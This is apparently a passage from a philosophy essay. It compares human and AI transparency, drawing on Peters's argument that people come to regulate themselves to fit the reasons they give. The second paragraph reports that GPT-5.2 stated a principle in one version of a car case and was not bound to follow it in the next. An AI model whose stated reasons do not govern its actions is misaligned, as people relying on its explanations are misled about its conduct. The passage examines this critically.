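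Peters accepts this evidence but thinks the comparison with AI overlooks how people often start to regulate themselves to fit the reasons they give. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has a motive to apply the same standard to the next applicant, because her colleagues may hold her to it. Her explanation can therefore become a good guide to her later decisions even if it was inaccurate at first. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than AI systems. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

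Peters wrote about systems in which one program explains another's decisions without influencing them. A language model's explanation can influence what it writes later in the same conversation, so the contrast is less sharp than it was in 2022. But GPT-5.2 answered the two versions of the car case separately, and nothing required its second answer to follow the principle it had stated in the first. A person who stated that principle and met the second case a minute later would probably follow the principle or feel that she had to explain why not.
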